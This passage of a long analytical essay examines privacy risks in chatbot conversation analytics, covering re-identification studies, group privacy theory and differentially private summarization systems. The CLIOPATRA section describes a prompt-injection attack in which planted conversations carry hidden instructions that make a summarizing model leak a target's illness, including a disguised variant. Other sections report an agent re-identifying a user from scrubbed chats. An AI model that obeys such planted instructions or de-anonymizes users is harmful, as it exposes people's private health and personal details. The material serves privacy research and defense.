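Interviewers ask people to describe their work, but most chatbot users have no reason to do so. Ko and colleagues looked at 1,916 ChatGPT sessions from at most 12 people connected to their research team. They selected 30 conversations that touched on private matters, masked the names, email addresses and file paths, and gave all 30 to an agent with web access. The agent identified one person, correctly, by combining a rough location, a job, a research topic and the timing of events in that person's career. Most of the other conversations led only to a broad group of candidates.

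That is a low yield from conversations chosen for their private content, and a reason not to apply the Hacker News figures to chat logs. The agent probably couldn't identify Marta from her request for leave, since many nurses work nights and some of them separated in March. Her pseudonymous record is riskier because it also contains her questions about her son's rare blood disorder. If the family had once run a public fundraiser for him, an agent could find it and then check whether the mother's job fits the night shifts.

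Even a low re-identification rate could be enough for someone who wants to reach a group. Suppose a contractor with 20 million scrubbed conversations uses a cheap model to pick out 20,000 about unpaid debts, then has an AI agent try to identify the person behind each one. At $1 to $4 a search, this would cost $20,000 to $80,000. At the 3.4% rate from the Anthropic interviews, it would produce about 680 names. Ordinary conversations would probably yield fewer, but a tenth as many might be enough for a lender or a swindler.

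A provider may not need a user's name to trace a conversation, because it can look for the matching account. Some companies offer to pass a user's messages to a chatbot without revealing who sent them. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether the provider could match such messages to earlier conversations under the same person's account. They compared the embeddings of new and old conversations from two public collections, WildChat and SWE-Chat. SWE-Chat contains conversations between programmers and coding agents.

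The attack correctly linked at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of about 30 programmers, and for up to 10% of WildChat users. Random guessing would have linked at most 1% of WildChat users. Software that disguised writing style and replaced identifying details made little difference to the attack's success, presumably because people kept returning to the same subjects.

The WildChat result is weaker than it looks because, at the setting that produced it, the attack also wrongly matched 10% of people with no earlier conversations on file. If there were as many of these newcomers as returning users, at least half the people it flagged would be false matches. Such matches would be a poor basis for accusing anyone, but an advertiser could tolerate the errors more easily because showing an advertisement to the wrong person costs little.

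### What a cluster summary can reveal

A cluster summary should be much harder to trace because it describes many conversations in a sentence or two, but whether it protects people depends on how the provider produces it. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and unique phrases in 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics. A program sorted the conversations into 54 clusters and summarized each by quoting examples. Planted text appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any.

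The summaries exposed 51 of 1,835 planted items, or 2.8%, so the leak affected few of the imaginary users' conversations, even though nearly every cluster's summary contained a planted item. Mehta then withheld clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and deleted anything that looked like an identifier. No planted text appeared after these changes, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32.

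The zero result is less reassuring because the deletion rules included patterns written to catch the planted text. Mehta applied the two safeguards together, so the test did not separate their effects. The test also detected only exact copies, so it would have missed a summary that described someone recognizably in new words. *CanaryBench* did not test a system that, like Clio, paraphrases conversations instead of quoting them.

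*CLIOPATRA* describes an attack on a local copy of Clio containing 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and an artificial medical conversation, in which a user mentioned an age, a sex, some symptoms and an illness. The attacker knew the age, the sex and one symptom, and wanted to learn the illness. To do this, the attacker plants conversations similar enough to the target's to land in the same cluster. These contain hidden instructions that lead the summarizing model to include the target's details in its description. The attacker then reads the illness in the published summary.

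The researchers repeated this for 100 targets. On a copy of Clio that ran on Qwen models, the attacker could answer for 65 of them, and 98.4% of those answers were right. On a copy that ran on Claude models, as Anthropic's does, the attacker could answer for only 17 but was right every time. A model that saw no summaries and guessed from age, sex and symptom alone was right for 22 of the 100. It had to guess for every target, and nothing showed which guesses were correct, whereas the attacker could usually tell.

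The main experiments did not include Clio's privacy auditor. The researchers tested it separately on 163 summaries that had revealed the illness, and it flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the top grade, on the grounds that they contained no names and that age and sex are common facts. That reasoning works if the reader is a stranger, but not if the reader already knows that a particular 47-year-old man has trouble breathing.

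Attacks succeeded much less often as the data grew. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share of targets exposed dropped from 26% among 1,000 conversations to 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Each study in Anthropic's pilot used about 250,000 conversations. The researchers also made sure that the target's conversation was in the sample, which a real attacker could not do. They used artificial patients for ethical reasons and did not attack Anthropic's live system.

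Privacy specialists would still count the 2% as a serious failure, because they judge a system by its most exposed users as well as its average one. The attack is less useful for targeting, because the attacker has to start with a particular person and some knowledge of their health, and learns one more fact about them. An employer could use it to confirm a suspicion about one worker, but a company could not use it to find distressed people it has never heard of.

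### The audit and the dispute over planted chats

The privacy laboratory at Imperial College London re-identified no one in two weeks, but it was working on a different problem from the one in *CLIOPATRA*. Anthropic gave the laboratory the clusters it was about to publish from the pilot, its list of the outcomes that would count as harm, and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more. Unlike *CLIOPATRA*, the audit used output from real users. The auditors worked as outsiders and planted no conversations.

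They came closest to a breach when they linked one cluster, with high confidence, to a popular open-source software project whose wording had carried over into the cluster's description. They could not connect the project's use to any person or organization, so Anthropic did not count this as a violation. It still plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially and make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases. A higher minimum should also make an attack with planted chats harder, because the attacker would need more accounts.

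Anthropic considered planted conversations and decided they were not a serious risk. It publishes the dates a study covers only afterwards, so an outsider would not know when to plant conversations or what the study was about. The planted conversations would also have to be picked at random from an enormous number of others, be grouped into one cluster and get past both automated and human review. Anthropic calls such an attack possible, but "far out of proportion to the reward".

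The latest version of *CLIOPATRA* replies that this underestimates who might try. Now that outside teams help design studies, a researcher or someone close to one could know the plans in advance. The pilot suggests that this is a realistic worry. Its partnerships began in February 2026 and its conversations came from April and May, so insiders may have known a study's questions while users were still writing the conversations it sampled. Anthropic considered dishonest researchers and concluded that they could realistically exploit only a study's design, which its staff review. But it treated them separately from people who plant chats, and reviewing a study's design would not reveal chats planted from ordinary accounts.

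The two sides also disagree about scale. An attacker might have to insert millions of conversations for enough of them to reach the sample, which Anthropic regards as a strong defence. *CLIOPATRA* cites Anthropic's own threat report from September 2026, which describes malicious actors who routinely operate on that scale. The researchers accept that human reviewers might catch a suspicious summary, so they built a version of the attack that disguises the illness as part of a harmless request. On the Claude copy, with 1,000 conversations and five known symptoms, this version still exposed 25% of targets, compared with 26% for the undisguised version. They tested the disguise on automated checks for personal details but not on Anthropic's reviewers.

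## The view that a group can be wronged when no member is identified

Suppose every attempt to trace conversations fails. A provider finds that people who write late at night about a separation often click on offers of quick loans, and a lender then advertises to users who fit that description. One of them is Marta Reyes, whose name the lender never learns. Bun and colleagues would see no breach of her privacy, but defenders of group privacy think somebody may still have wronged her and the others by grouping them in order to sell to them.

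The fullest statement of this view is *Group Privacy*, a collection of essays edited by Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot (2017). The editors ask whether a group can have privacy of its own or only the sum of its members' privacy. The contributors disagree, but most think that rules about identifiable individuals are too narrow. In her own chapter, Taylor points out that even if a person may be able to hide in the crowd in a large data set, the crowd stays visible, which may be all a government needs to locate an ethnic minority or a political network. Puri (2020), in *A Theory of Group Privacy*, adds that people can lose autonomy and control over how society sees them while remaining anonymous.

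### Congregations and clusters

Members of a congregation know that they form a group. They recognize one another, can meet to discuss a threat and can choose someone to speak for them. Taylor contrasts such groups with those that an algorithm puts together, whose members often don't know they belong. One of her examples is a project in the Dutch city of Eindhoven that used scents, lights and colours to influence people's behaviour in busy nightlife streets. Anyone who went out there at the right time became part of the group, and the organizers didn't need to know who they were.

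A cluster of chatbot conversations is a group of the second kind. When Clio sorts conversations by what users asked for, it may put Marta's request for leave with those of other exhausted workers. If the analyst asks about family life instead, it may put her with people who are separating, or with parents of sick children. Floridi argues that all groups are formed this way. Someone with a purpose chooses the features that matter for it, and the group is whoever has those features. A shop that wants to advertise to pregnant women in Oxford creates that group by looking for it. The women are pregnant whether or not the shop looks for them, but only its interest in selling to them makes them a group.

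Nobody could therefore list in advance all the groups that deserve protection. Three people can form eight groups, counting the empty one, and thirty people can form more than a billion. On Floridi's account, no list is necessary, because the act that creates a group also gives its members something to object to.

Floridi's main example of privacy that belongs to a group as a whole is a private funeral, where relatives and close friends want to keep outsiders away from an experience they share. Distressed chatbot users have shared nothing with one another, so they have no common secret to keep. Their concern is instead that outsiders will work out facts about them, and the funeral example does little to show that they have a joint right to prevent this.

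### What consent and individual rights leave out

Privacy protection has relied for decades on asking for consent and making data anonymous. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, argue that neither is enough. On consent, they argue that a few people who disclose something can expose the many who do not.

If 5% of a provider's million users agree to let it study their conversations, and 2% of those 50,000 people say they are distressed, the provider has 1,000 examples. That is enough to estimate the share of distressed people among those who agreed, usually to within about a tenth of a percentage point. The provider can also learn which words, hours and habits go with distress, and then look for the same signs in the accounts of the 950,000 people who refused. If 2% of them are also distressed, a model that recognized 60% of those 19,000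 people would find 11,400. It would also flag some people by mistake, and it might do worse if those who agreed differ from those who refused. But no one who refused could have prevented the provider from learning the pattern.

Consent could still protect these people if the provider had to ask again before applying the model to anyone. A single privacy setting may cover only permission to learn from a person, which is separate from permission to assess that person. Anonymity would not help these people, because the provider can show an advertisement to an account without knowing who owns it.

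European law also gives people rights to see, correct and delete data about themselves, but someone who doesn't know that a company has placed them in a group is unlikely to use these rights. Taylor notes that an organization working with anonymous data has no duty to tell people about it, and that it is practically impossible to establish whether a particular person's data was misused in this way.

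Van der Sloot explains in *The individual in the Big Data era* that courts have been little help. The European Convention on Human Rights originally let groups as well as individuals complain to the institutions that supervised it. The European Court of Human Rights later limited privacy complaints largely to people who could show that they had personally suffered. It usually rejects complaints about harm that has not happened yet, is merely suspected, affects other people or is too slight, though it has made exceptions for secret surveillance. A person in Marta's position could at most suspect that the provider had singled her out, and she might have lost very little.

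Van der Sloot compares the problem to pollution. It is often hard to prove that dirty air caused a particular person's illness, so environmental law also allows claims about damage to the environment itself. The court took a step in this direction in April 2024, when it let an association of older Swiss women bring a climate case under the article that protects private life but rejected four individual members' complaints. However, a cluster of chatbot users lacks the rules, officers and lawyers that the association had.

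### When other people's data describe you

Viljoen's *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) explains why more control over our own data would not solve this. In her example, the authorities photograph a prisoner's tattoo and add the photo to a database. A company uses the database to build a tool that recognizes gang tattoos, and the police use the tool to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. The prisoner, Adam, probably would have refused if he could, which would have protected Ben as well.

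Viljoen then changes the story so that Adam has left his gang and regrets joining it. He posts his tattoo on a website for enthusiasts and labels it as a gang tattoo, hoping to help identify other members. The company buys the website and builds the same tool. Adam has now shared his data willingly and approves of how the company uses it, but Ben is no better off.

Viljoen calls Adam's dealings with the company a vertical relation and the link between Adam and Ben a horizontal one. Privacy law deals mostly with the vertical relation, but the company wants Adam's data mainly because it can apply what it learns to everyone who resembles him. Viljoen argues that collecting data is wrong when it creates or worsens unjust inequality, and that democratic institutions should decide which uses to allow. That standard would permit some projects that individuals object to and forbid some that every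 contributor has agreed to.

Mühlhoff (2022) calls what Ben has lost "predictive privacy". Someone violates the predictive privacy of a person or group by predicting sensitive information about them from many other people's data, without their knowledge and against their will. A provider would do this if it ran its distress model on a man who had never mentioned distress.

Bun and colleagues would disagree, because the prediction would be the same whether or not his own records had helped to train the model. For Mühlhoff, it is enough that someone used other people's data to obtain sensitive information that he had not chosen to reveal. This standard would be too broad if it applied to everyone, because a pharmacist who notices a customer's yellow skin and suspects liver disease also relies on what doctors have learned from other patients. But Mühlhoff proposes predictive privacy as a collective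 good for data protection law, which mostly covers organizations that process data systematically, not a pharmacist's suspicion about one customer.

In 2018 two Oxford researchers, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, proposed a right to reasonable inferences. It would apply to high-risk inferences, such as ones that invade someone's privacy, damage their reputation, or are hard to check but guide important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it and why it is relevant to the company's purpose, and show that the data and methods are reliable. The person concerned could then challenge the inference.

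The lender's inference might fail this test even if late-night messages about a separation predict borrowing very well, because they may still be an unacceptable basis for offering someone expensive credit. But the right belongs to individuals, and Marta cannot challenge an inference she has never heard of. The duty to justify it in advance would protect her better, because it doesn't depend on her finding out.

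### The Havasupai blood samples

The best-known dispute about research on a group concerned blood samples from the Havasupai, a Native American people of several hundred who live in and around the Grand Canyon in Arizona. Many of them had type 2 diabetes, and from 1990 members gave blood to researchers from Arizona State University in the hope of learning why. The broad consent form described a study of the causes of behavioural and medical disorders. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the ancient migrations of the tribe's ancestors.

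The tribe found out in 2003, when a member, Carletta Tilousi, attended a doctoral student's presentation at the university and asked whether he had permission to use the blood. The tribe banned the university's staff from its reservation and sued, as did some of its members. A trial court dismissed the case on procedural grounds, but an appeal court revived it in 2008. In April 2010 the university's governing board agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members, return the remaining samples and provide other help. The geneticist who had led the work maintained that the consent form covered it.

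Research like this can affect the whole tribe without naming any donor. If a paper reports inbreeding among the Havasupai, readers may think differently of every member, including those who never gave blood. The migration research implied that the tribe's ancestors came from Asia, whereas its tradition holds that the Havasupai originated in the canyon. Some members feared that this would weaken the tribe's claim to its land. The tradition and the land belong to the tribe as a whole, so damage to either is hard to describe as several hundred separate injuries.

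However, the donors could also complain as individuals that researchers had used their blood for purposes they had not understood or agreed to. The case settled before any court decided whether the tribe had a privacy right of its own, and the money went to individuals. The Havasupai had a council, lawyers, and a reservation from which they could ban people, but they learned of the research by chance, 13 years after the first samples were taken. People in a cluster of distressed users would have much less opportunity to discover what a company had learned about them, and they would have no council to act for them if they did.

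### Whether strangers can hold a right together

Philosophers disagree about what rights are for. Some think a right protects an interest of the person or group that holds it. Others think it gives the holder control over what other people must do, including the power to release them from a duty. The Havasupai can hold rights as a group on either account, because they have common interests and can make decisions together. A cluster of distressed users cannot make decisions together, and its members have similar interests but do not share them the way a tribe shares its land.

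Floridi replies that a collection can have properties that its members lack. A pile of books can be too heavy for one person to lift even though each book is light, and a nation has a right to self-determination that no citizen has alone. Other properties pass from the members to the collection, as when a pile can catch fire because each book can. He thinks that group privacy is sometimes a property of the first kind and sometimes of the second.

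Floridi bases the stronger version, in which the right belongs to the group itself, on a theory of identity. He argues that information about a person or a group is part of what makes them who they are, so taking it is more like kidnapping than trespassing. This argument fits the Havasupai well, since the migration research contradicted their account of who they are, but it fits a cluster badly, because there was no group identity to take before the provider decided which features define the cluster.

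His better answer is the American class action, a lawsuit that one or a few people bring on behalf of many. In a case about clothes dryers that could allegedly catch fire, people who had bought certain Electrolux models between 2002 and 2011 could be eligible for benefits. The buyers were a group only because the lawsuit defined them as one. Strangers can therefore have claims that somebody else enforces for them. But each buyer's claim came from buying a dryer, so the example supports pooling individual claims more than it supports a separate group claim.

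For groups that an algorithm creates, this weaker version is probably as much as the theory can establish. Floridi regards it as the least we should accept, and thinks even this would require changes to the law. He compares most of us to sardines. Fishermen are after the shoal rather than any particular fish, so we may have to protect the shoal to save one sardine.

### Who could give permission

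If 10,000 distressed users had a joint right over what a provider could learn about them, the provider would presumably need their permission. To ask for it, the provider would have to find these users and tell them it had identified them as distressed, which is the kind of intrusion the right is meant to prevent. It would also need a rule for disagreements. If every user had a veto, one person could block a study that the other 9,999 wanted. Under the same rule, a single smoker could have stopped the research that linked smoking to cancer. If a majority could decide, the outvoted users would lose their protection. People who become distressed next year would have no vote, though the findings would apply to them too.

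Defenders of group privacy can avoid these problems by giving up the idea of permission. Van der Sloot favours theories that place duties on whoever gathers and uses data, without requiring proof that an individual has suffered. In *Group Privacy*, Mantelero argues for collective data protection, in which somebody represents the interests of the people affected. A public regulator could do this, much as an environmental agency can act against a factory before anyone nearby falls ill.

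This solution works better for some groups than for others. A regulator could reasonably speak for people in debt. Dissidents may have more to fear from the state than from the chatbot company, and they would gain little from a representative appointed by the state.

### Whether the harm is anything new

A sceptic could accept that the lender behaved badly and still see no need for group privacy. If Marta takes a loan she cannot repay, the harm falls on her, and the harm to the group is just the total of what she and others like her suffer. This seems right for most commercial targeting. The total still matters, because each person's share may be too small for anyone to act on. If 10,000 people each pay $20 more for credit, the lender gains $200,000 but none of them has a good reason to sue, so a system that relies on individual complaints would miss the harm.

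The wrong might also be discrimination, but discrimination law would cover only some of these segments. It protects people who share listed traits, such as race or sex, and can sometimes cover a segment that closely matches one. Writing about a separation at two in the morning is not a listed trait, and a segment based on it might include men and women of every race in ordinary proportions. Legislators could add traits to the list, but they would struggle to keep up with analysts, who can create a new segment in an afternoon.

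Dwork and Mulligan would call this a problem of unfair treatment and regulate the treatment. Group privacy theorists would often forbid the same things, but they would step in earlier, at the profiling stage. Floridi observes that people often object more to the profiling itself than to how a company treats them afterwards. Stepping in early also helps in practice when the treatment is hard to notice. Marta sees an ordinary loan advertisement and can't tell why it appeared. And if a government is sorting citizens to find dissidents, it would be too late to object once the arrests had begun.

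### Research that helps the group

An absolute right against inferences would stop much of medicine and social science, including research that exposes discrimination. Floridi's theory does not require such a right, because he holds that creating a group is justified if it is done for a justified purpose. A provider that groups distressed users to improve its crisis advice could produce the same cluster as one that wants to sell them loans, but only the second would wrong them.

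Raymond, who has worked for aid and human rights organizations, proposes a stricter rule in the same volume for groups that map crises with satellite images, phone records and social media. He argues that these groups protect information about individuals but neglect what he calls demographically identifiable information, which can expose a whole population to attack. He says that before collecting data, they should work out how others could use it to harm that population, and that they should stop if they cannot do so with reasonable certainty. But an agency that refused to map a refugee camp because an army might use the map could also fail to deliver food there. Raymond accepts that the rule may seem to conflict with the duty to help, but he thinks that refusing to experiment on people in a disaster is part of respecting them.

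A test based on purpose is also difficult to apply to published findings, because a provider with an excellent purpose still can't control what readers do with them. If it reports that distressed users often ask about debt late at night, both a charity and a lender can read that. Anthropic's threat model covers small, recognizable groups. Under group privacy theory, a provider would also consider whether publishing a description of a large group would make it easier for someone to exploit its members. This is almost never the case for a cluster about debugging Python, but for distressed or dissenting users it depends on whether a reader can use the published pattern to reach the people it describes.

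## Whether differential privacy can protect conversations, and what it leaves visible

Clio's designers found differential privacy hard to apply to free text, but Google researchers have since built two systems that apply it to chatbot conversations. Both limit what a published result can reveal about any one conversation, while keeping large groups visible by design. A provider that used them could make it harder for Marta Reyes's colleagues to learn about her from its findings, but a lender could still learn a lot about people like her.

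### A word, a conversation or a person

Differential privacy protects one record at a time. A table of hospital patients usually has one row per patient, so protecting a row protects a patient. Chatbot data has no such natural unit. Marta's distress shows in several sentences of her request for leave. The same conversation mentions her manager, Tom Hale, and her husband, neither of whom wrote any of it. Her account also holds last month's questions about her son's illness. Whoever designs the analysis must decide what counts as one record, and the same ε can give strong or weak protection depending on that choice.

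The smallest possible unit is a word, in which case replacing any single word is guaranteed to barely change the result. This could hide the word "suicide" in Marta's message, but her remarks about not sleeping and her husband moving out would still suggest that she was in trouble. If ε is 1 for each word and 40 words point to the same fact, the bound for all 40 together is 40, which gives that fact almost no protection.

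Protecting a whole conversation hides everything in it, including the fact that it took place. This works well for someone who uses a chatbot once. But if Marta has had 30 conversations about her separation, each with an ε of 1, the bound on ε for all of them is 30, so together they could make a result up to ten trillion times more likely than it would be without them.

User-level protection covers everything in an account, but it requires more noise or a cap on how much each account can contribute. *Scalable Private Partition Selection via Adaptive Weighting* (2025) uses this user-level definition for published lists, where each user holds a set of items. A person with two accounts would still count as two users.

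None of these units covers the people users write about. Suppose 30 nurses complain to a chatbot about Tom Hale. Removing any one nurse's data leaves 29 complaints, so a system with a user-level guarantee could publish "complaints about Tom Hale" as a topic, even though he has never used the chatbot. The provider would need a separate safeguard, such as a ban on names.

Related data cause a similar problem. Ghosh and Kleinberg (2017), in *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, studied how much an observer can infer about one person from a protected result. ε limits this inference when people's data are independent, but when the data are correlated, as they often are among relatives and friends, the observer may learn far more than that limit. In some of their models, protection weakens gradually as ε rises and then collapses once ε passes a critical value.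 Protection is stronger when the correlations are weak or when each person has strong links to only a few others. This is fairly reassuring for strangers who share a cluster, but less so for a workplace or a protest movement whose members write about the same events.

### Why rare items disappear

To publish the size of a fixed category, a provider can add noise to the count. Publishing a list of topics found in the conversations is harder, because a topic's presence on the list can expose someone. Suppose Marta is the only user who has ever named her son's disorder. If the name appears on the list, it must have come from her data, and a colleague who knows about the boy could guess who wrote about it.

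The usual solution is to count how many users mentioned each item, add noise, and publish only items whose noisy count exceeds a cutoff. *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy* (2026) traces this method to a 2009 study on releasing queries from a search log.

The cutoff must be high enough that an item with only one user almost never passes. Its chance of passing must be no greater than δ, the allowance for rare failures. The probability that Laplace noise exceeds a number t is ½e^(−εt). Setting this equal to δ, solving for t and adding the one real user gives

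cutoff = 1 + ln(1/(2δ))/ε

With one item per user, ε = 1 and δ = 10^-6, the cutoff is 14.1 users. Other versions of the rule differ slightly. *An Iconic Heavy Hitter Algorithm Made Private* (2025), for example, allows for noise of up to ln(2/δ)/ε, which is 14.5 at these settings, compared with 13.1 in the rule above.

The formula also gives the chance that an item will appear in the published list.

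| Users who mentioned the item | Chance that the item appears |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million |
| 5 | 1 in 18,000 |
| 10 | 0.8% |
| 14 | 44% |
| 20 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | practically certain |

If eight activists discussed the same planned demonstration, it would have about a 0.1% chance of appearing on the list. The cutoff exists to protect individuals, but it also protects a small dissenting group like this one. A movement of 200 people would almost certainly appear, and so would the 10,000 distressed users.

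### Urania

In *URANIA*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built a system that produces cluster summaries like Clio's but guarantees differential privacy for each conversation. The system starts with a list of permitted keywords. In one version, a language model generates three to five keywords for each conversation, the system keeps those that pass a cutoff like the one above, and a model cuts the remaining thousands to about 200. The rest of the process has five steps.

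1. A model summarizes each conversation in up to 20 words and converts the summary into an embedding, much as Clio does.
2. A private version of k-means finds the cluster centres, with enough noise that no single conversation has much influence on them. It releases only the centres, because a list of which conversations belong to which cluster would not be private. The system then assigns each conversation to its nearest centre internally.
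3. The system adds noise to the number of conversations in each cluster and skips clusters that fall below a minimum size.
4. It takes a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster, and a model picks up to five permitted keywords for each one. The system counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent.
5. A model writes a title and a two-sentence summary from those keywords alone.

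The model in the last step never receives a conversation, so it cannot repeat a phrase from one. This removes the weakness that *CLIOPATRA* exploited in Clio, where a planted instruction could reach the model that writes the summary. In Urania, such an instruction could make the model choose the wrong keywords for the conversation that contains it, but could not make the model copy a mention of someone else's illness.

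Each conversation can contribute up to five keywords, which increases the noise. With ε = 1 and δ = 10^-6, Urania's rule for choosing keywords requires a noisy count above 66, compared with 14 if each conversation contributed only one. Protecting users who each had 20 conversations, and therefore up to 100 keywords, would raise the cutoff to about 1,300 under the same rule. Far more groups would fall below that cutoff, but a keyword shared by 10,000 distressed users would still pass.

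Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. They compared it with a simplified copy of Clio, since Anthropic has not published Clio's code. The clustering, keyword counts, cluster sizes and keyword list each use part of the privacy budget, and together they give a total ε of 5 at the strictest setting and 17 at the loosest. Both are well above the traditional guideline of 1 or less. At an ε of 5, including one conversation can make a result up to 148 times more likely, and at 17, up to about 24 million times.

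At a total privacy budget of 17, Urania's summaries covered 72% of the topics that the copy of Clio found. Coverage fell to 46% at a budget of 14, 27% at 8 and 8% at 5. Over the same range, the number of clusters dropped from about 3,700 to 300, mainly because private clustering produced fewer useful centres as the noise increased. Even with no noise, Urania covered only 91% of the topics, so working from keywords accounts for a small part of the loss. Liu and colleagues suspect that private clustering systematically leaves out some kinds of conversation but could not tell which, so a provider might not know which groups were missing from its findings.

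The summaries that remained were often vague. One user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian. The copy of Clio filed the conversation under Russian language support, while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", possibly because its keyword list did not include "Russian". When a language model compared the two systems' summaries, it picked Urania's summaries 62% to 70% of the time. But when a model scored each summary on its own, on a scale of 1 to 5, both systems averaged below 1.4. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that human readers might care more about the lost detail.

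Liu and colleagues also tested whether an outsider could detect a single medical conversation among 100 artificial ones by checking how closely any published summary resembled it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, the attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the copy of Clio. The comparison used only 200 runs of each system, so chance could easily explain the difference. The attack was also simple, and they call for stronger ones.

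The guarantee covers one conversation at a time, and extending it to everything a user has written remains an open problem. It also applies only to what the provider publishes. The company running Urania would still hold every conversation and know which account it came from.

### SHIP

It is hard to answer a question such as which medical tests doctors suggest for which symptoms from a cluster summary. In *SHIP*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) propose publishing a table instead. Analysts first write down the questions they want to answer. A language model then turns these into attributes, such as what the user wanted, the subject of the conversation and how the assistant responded.

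SHIP then builds a hierarchy of categories for each attribute, up to three levels deep. A model reads the conversations and suggests categories, and the system keeps those whose noisy counts pass a cutoff. Another model takes the surviving categories and suggests others that might be missing, based on general knowledge. SHIP sorts the leftover conversations again using the longer list, and any conversations in categories that are still too small go under "other".

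Every conversation now has a row of labels, such as text editing, proofreading and punctuation. SHIP cannot publish these rows because they describe real conversations. Instead, it measures how often labels occur alone and in combination, adds noise to the measurements and generates an artificial table with roughly the same patterns. Anyone can then query this table any number of times without using more of the privacy budget.

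Chen and colleagues tested SHIP on WildChat, using 300 questions with definite answers. An AI agent that could see only the published table answered 63% of them correctly at ε = 1, 53% at ε = 5 and 59% at ε = 10. With Urania's output, the agent answered 6% to 7% correctly. On a set of artificial conversations with known labels, the agent answered 67% to 72% correctly with SHIP and 3% to 23% with Urania.

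The test favoured SHIP because its questions were of the kind SHIP is built to answer, and its correct answers for WildChat were based on a three-level set of categories much like SHIP's own. Urania is better suited to exploring data when nobody yet knows what to ask. Even so, SHIP's accuracy barely depended on ε, so noise was probably not its main source of error, and facts about large categories can still be recovered under fairly strict privacy protection.

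Part of the reason is that SHIP analysed a random 2% of WildChat. An outsider doesn't know whether a particular conversation was in the sample, and this uncertainty provides some protection. To guarantee ε = 1 for the whole collection, the system can use an ε of about 4.5 on the sample, which requires less noise.

SHIP can also bring back groups that the first cutoff removed. When a model suggests a category without seeing any conversations, its name can't expose anyone, so a lower cutoff is safe. Chen and colleagues set it at a noisy count of 10 in the 2% sample, which corresponds to roughly 500 conversations in the full collection. At ε = 1, categories suggested this way held 38% of conversations at the most detailed level. "Drug withdrawal" could therefore appear as a category even if too few people had mentioned it for the system to discover it from their conversations.

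SHIP does badly when the order of events matters. At ε = 10, it described a conversation that moved through five subjects, from programming to history, only as "programming". Long sequences are so varied that nearly every one is rare. That rarity helps to hide Marta's particular history, from the separation to the sleepless nights to the thoughts of suicide, but does much less to hide how many people mention one of these things or two together.

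Those combinations are useful to a targeter. The researchers also ran SHIP on medical conversations and on complaints to the US consumer finance regulator, with questions that included what problems people had and what they wanted done. A lender with a similar table built from chatbot conversations could look up which worries most often accompany debt. The table would contain no real borrowers, but its figures for large groups would be accurate enough to plan an advertising campaign.

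### Noisy words and invented conversations

Another approach is to add noise to the text itself. In the simplest version, a program keeps each word with a fixed probability and otherwise replaces it with a random one from a list. With a list of 10,000 words and an ε of 1 per word, it would keep about one word in 3,700, and the result would be nonsense. Keeping half the words would require an ε of about 9.2 per word, or more than 1,800 for a 200-word message. Practical systems relax the guarantee so that similar words are more likely to be chosen as replacements. "Miserable" might become "unhappy", which keeps the text readable but also preserves most of its meaning, and therefore most of the evidence of which group it belongs to.

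Adding noise to whole sentences can hide a complete statement. A program converts a sentence into an embedding, shifts the embedding by a random amount, and writes or selects a sentence close to the new position. The other sentences can still reveal the same fact, as they would in Marta's request for leave.

A provider can generate private synthetic text instead of editing real conversations. One method trains a language model on the conversations, adding noise to limit the influence of each, then has the model write new ones. A second method, private evolution, doesn't train the model. The model writes many candidate texts, and the system matches each real conversation to the candidates it most resembles. The system then adds noise to the match counts and has the model write variations on the candidates with the highest counts.

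Chen and colleagues report that the most useful recent systems extract structured facts first, as SHIP does, and then write text from them. Among these, ACTG-ARL uses the facts to guide private training, and MAPLE uses them to guide private evolution. The resulting text can serve more purposes than a table built for particular questions, and targeting could be one of them. A company could use invented conversations with distressed users to train a model that recognizes distress, and the model could still work on live conversations even though no real person wrote the examples.

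### Hiding the fact about the group

Some researchers have tried to protect facts about the data as a whole. *Pufferfish*, by Kifer and Machanavajjhala, proposes a framework in which an expert lists possible secrets, which can include statements about a total as well as about a person. The expert also specifies which pairs of secrets an observer should not be able to tell apart, and describes what observers might already believe about how the data arose.

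Let s₁ and s₂ be one such pair, for example "2% of users are distressed" and "4% of users are distressed". Let θ be an observer's beliefs, M the procedure that produces the published result, and ω any possible result. Pufferfish privacy requires that

Pr[M(Data) = ω | s₁, θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(Data) = ω | s₂, θ]

and that the same is true with s₁ and s₂ exchanged. If an observer starts out thinking that s₁ is twice as likely as s₂, then at ε = 1 the result can at most persuade them that it is 5.4 times as likely. Ordinary differential privacy is closely related to the case where the secrets concern individual records and observers believe those records to be independent.

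The expert has to choose the pairs carefully. Kifer and Machanavajjhala describe one table that includes a man called Bob and no cancer patients, and another that omits Bob and includes 10,000 cancer patients. Making these tables indistinguishable would hide Bob, but nobody could use the result to estimate the number of cancer patients. The framework also depends on assumptions about observers, because a definition without any is hardly more useful than publishing nothing. *Pufferfish Privacy* (2022) adds that the framework's flexibility makes it difficult to design procedures that satisfy it.

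*Attribute Privacy* (Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings, 2020) applies Pufferfish to facts about groups. In a table with a row for each person and a column for each trait, differential privacy protects the rows, whereas attribute privacy protects chosen columns. The secret might be a fact about one data set, such as the share of a hospital's patients who have a disease, even when the national rate is public. It might also be a fact about the population the data came from. A lender would care more about the second kind, because it also applies to people who have not yet used the chatbot.

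Leaving out the sensitive column is not enough, because other columns may be correlated with it. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier attacks that recovered facts about a whole data set from a machine-learning model, even when the developers had tried to censor the trait or thought it irrelevant. For example, prices from an insurer's model might reveal how many men and women the insurer covers. An attacker can train many models on data sets with different proportions of men and women, learn how their prices differ, and compare the insurer's prices with them. Similarly, a model trained on chatbot conversations could reveal how many of them came from distressed people, even if nobody had labelled them.

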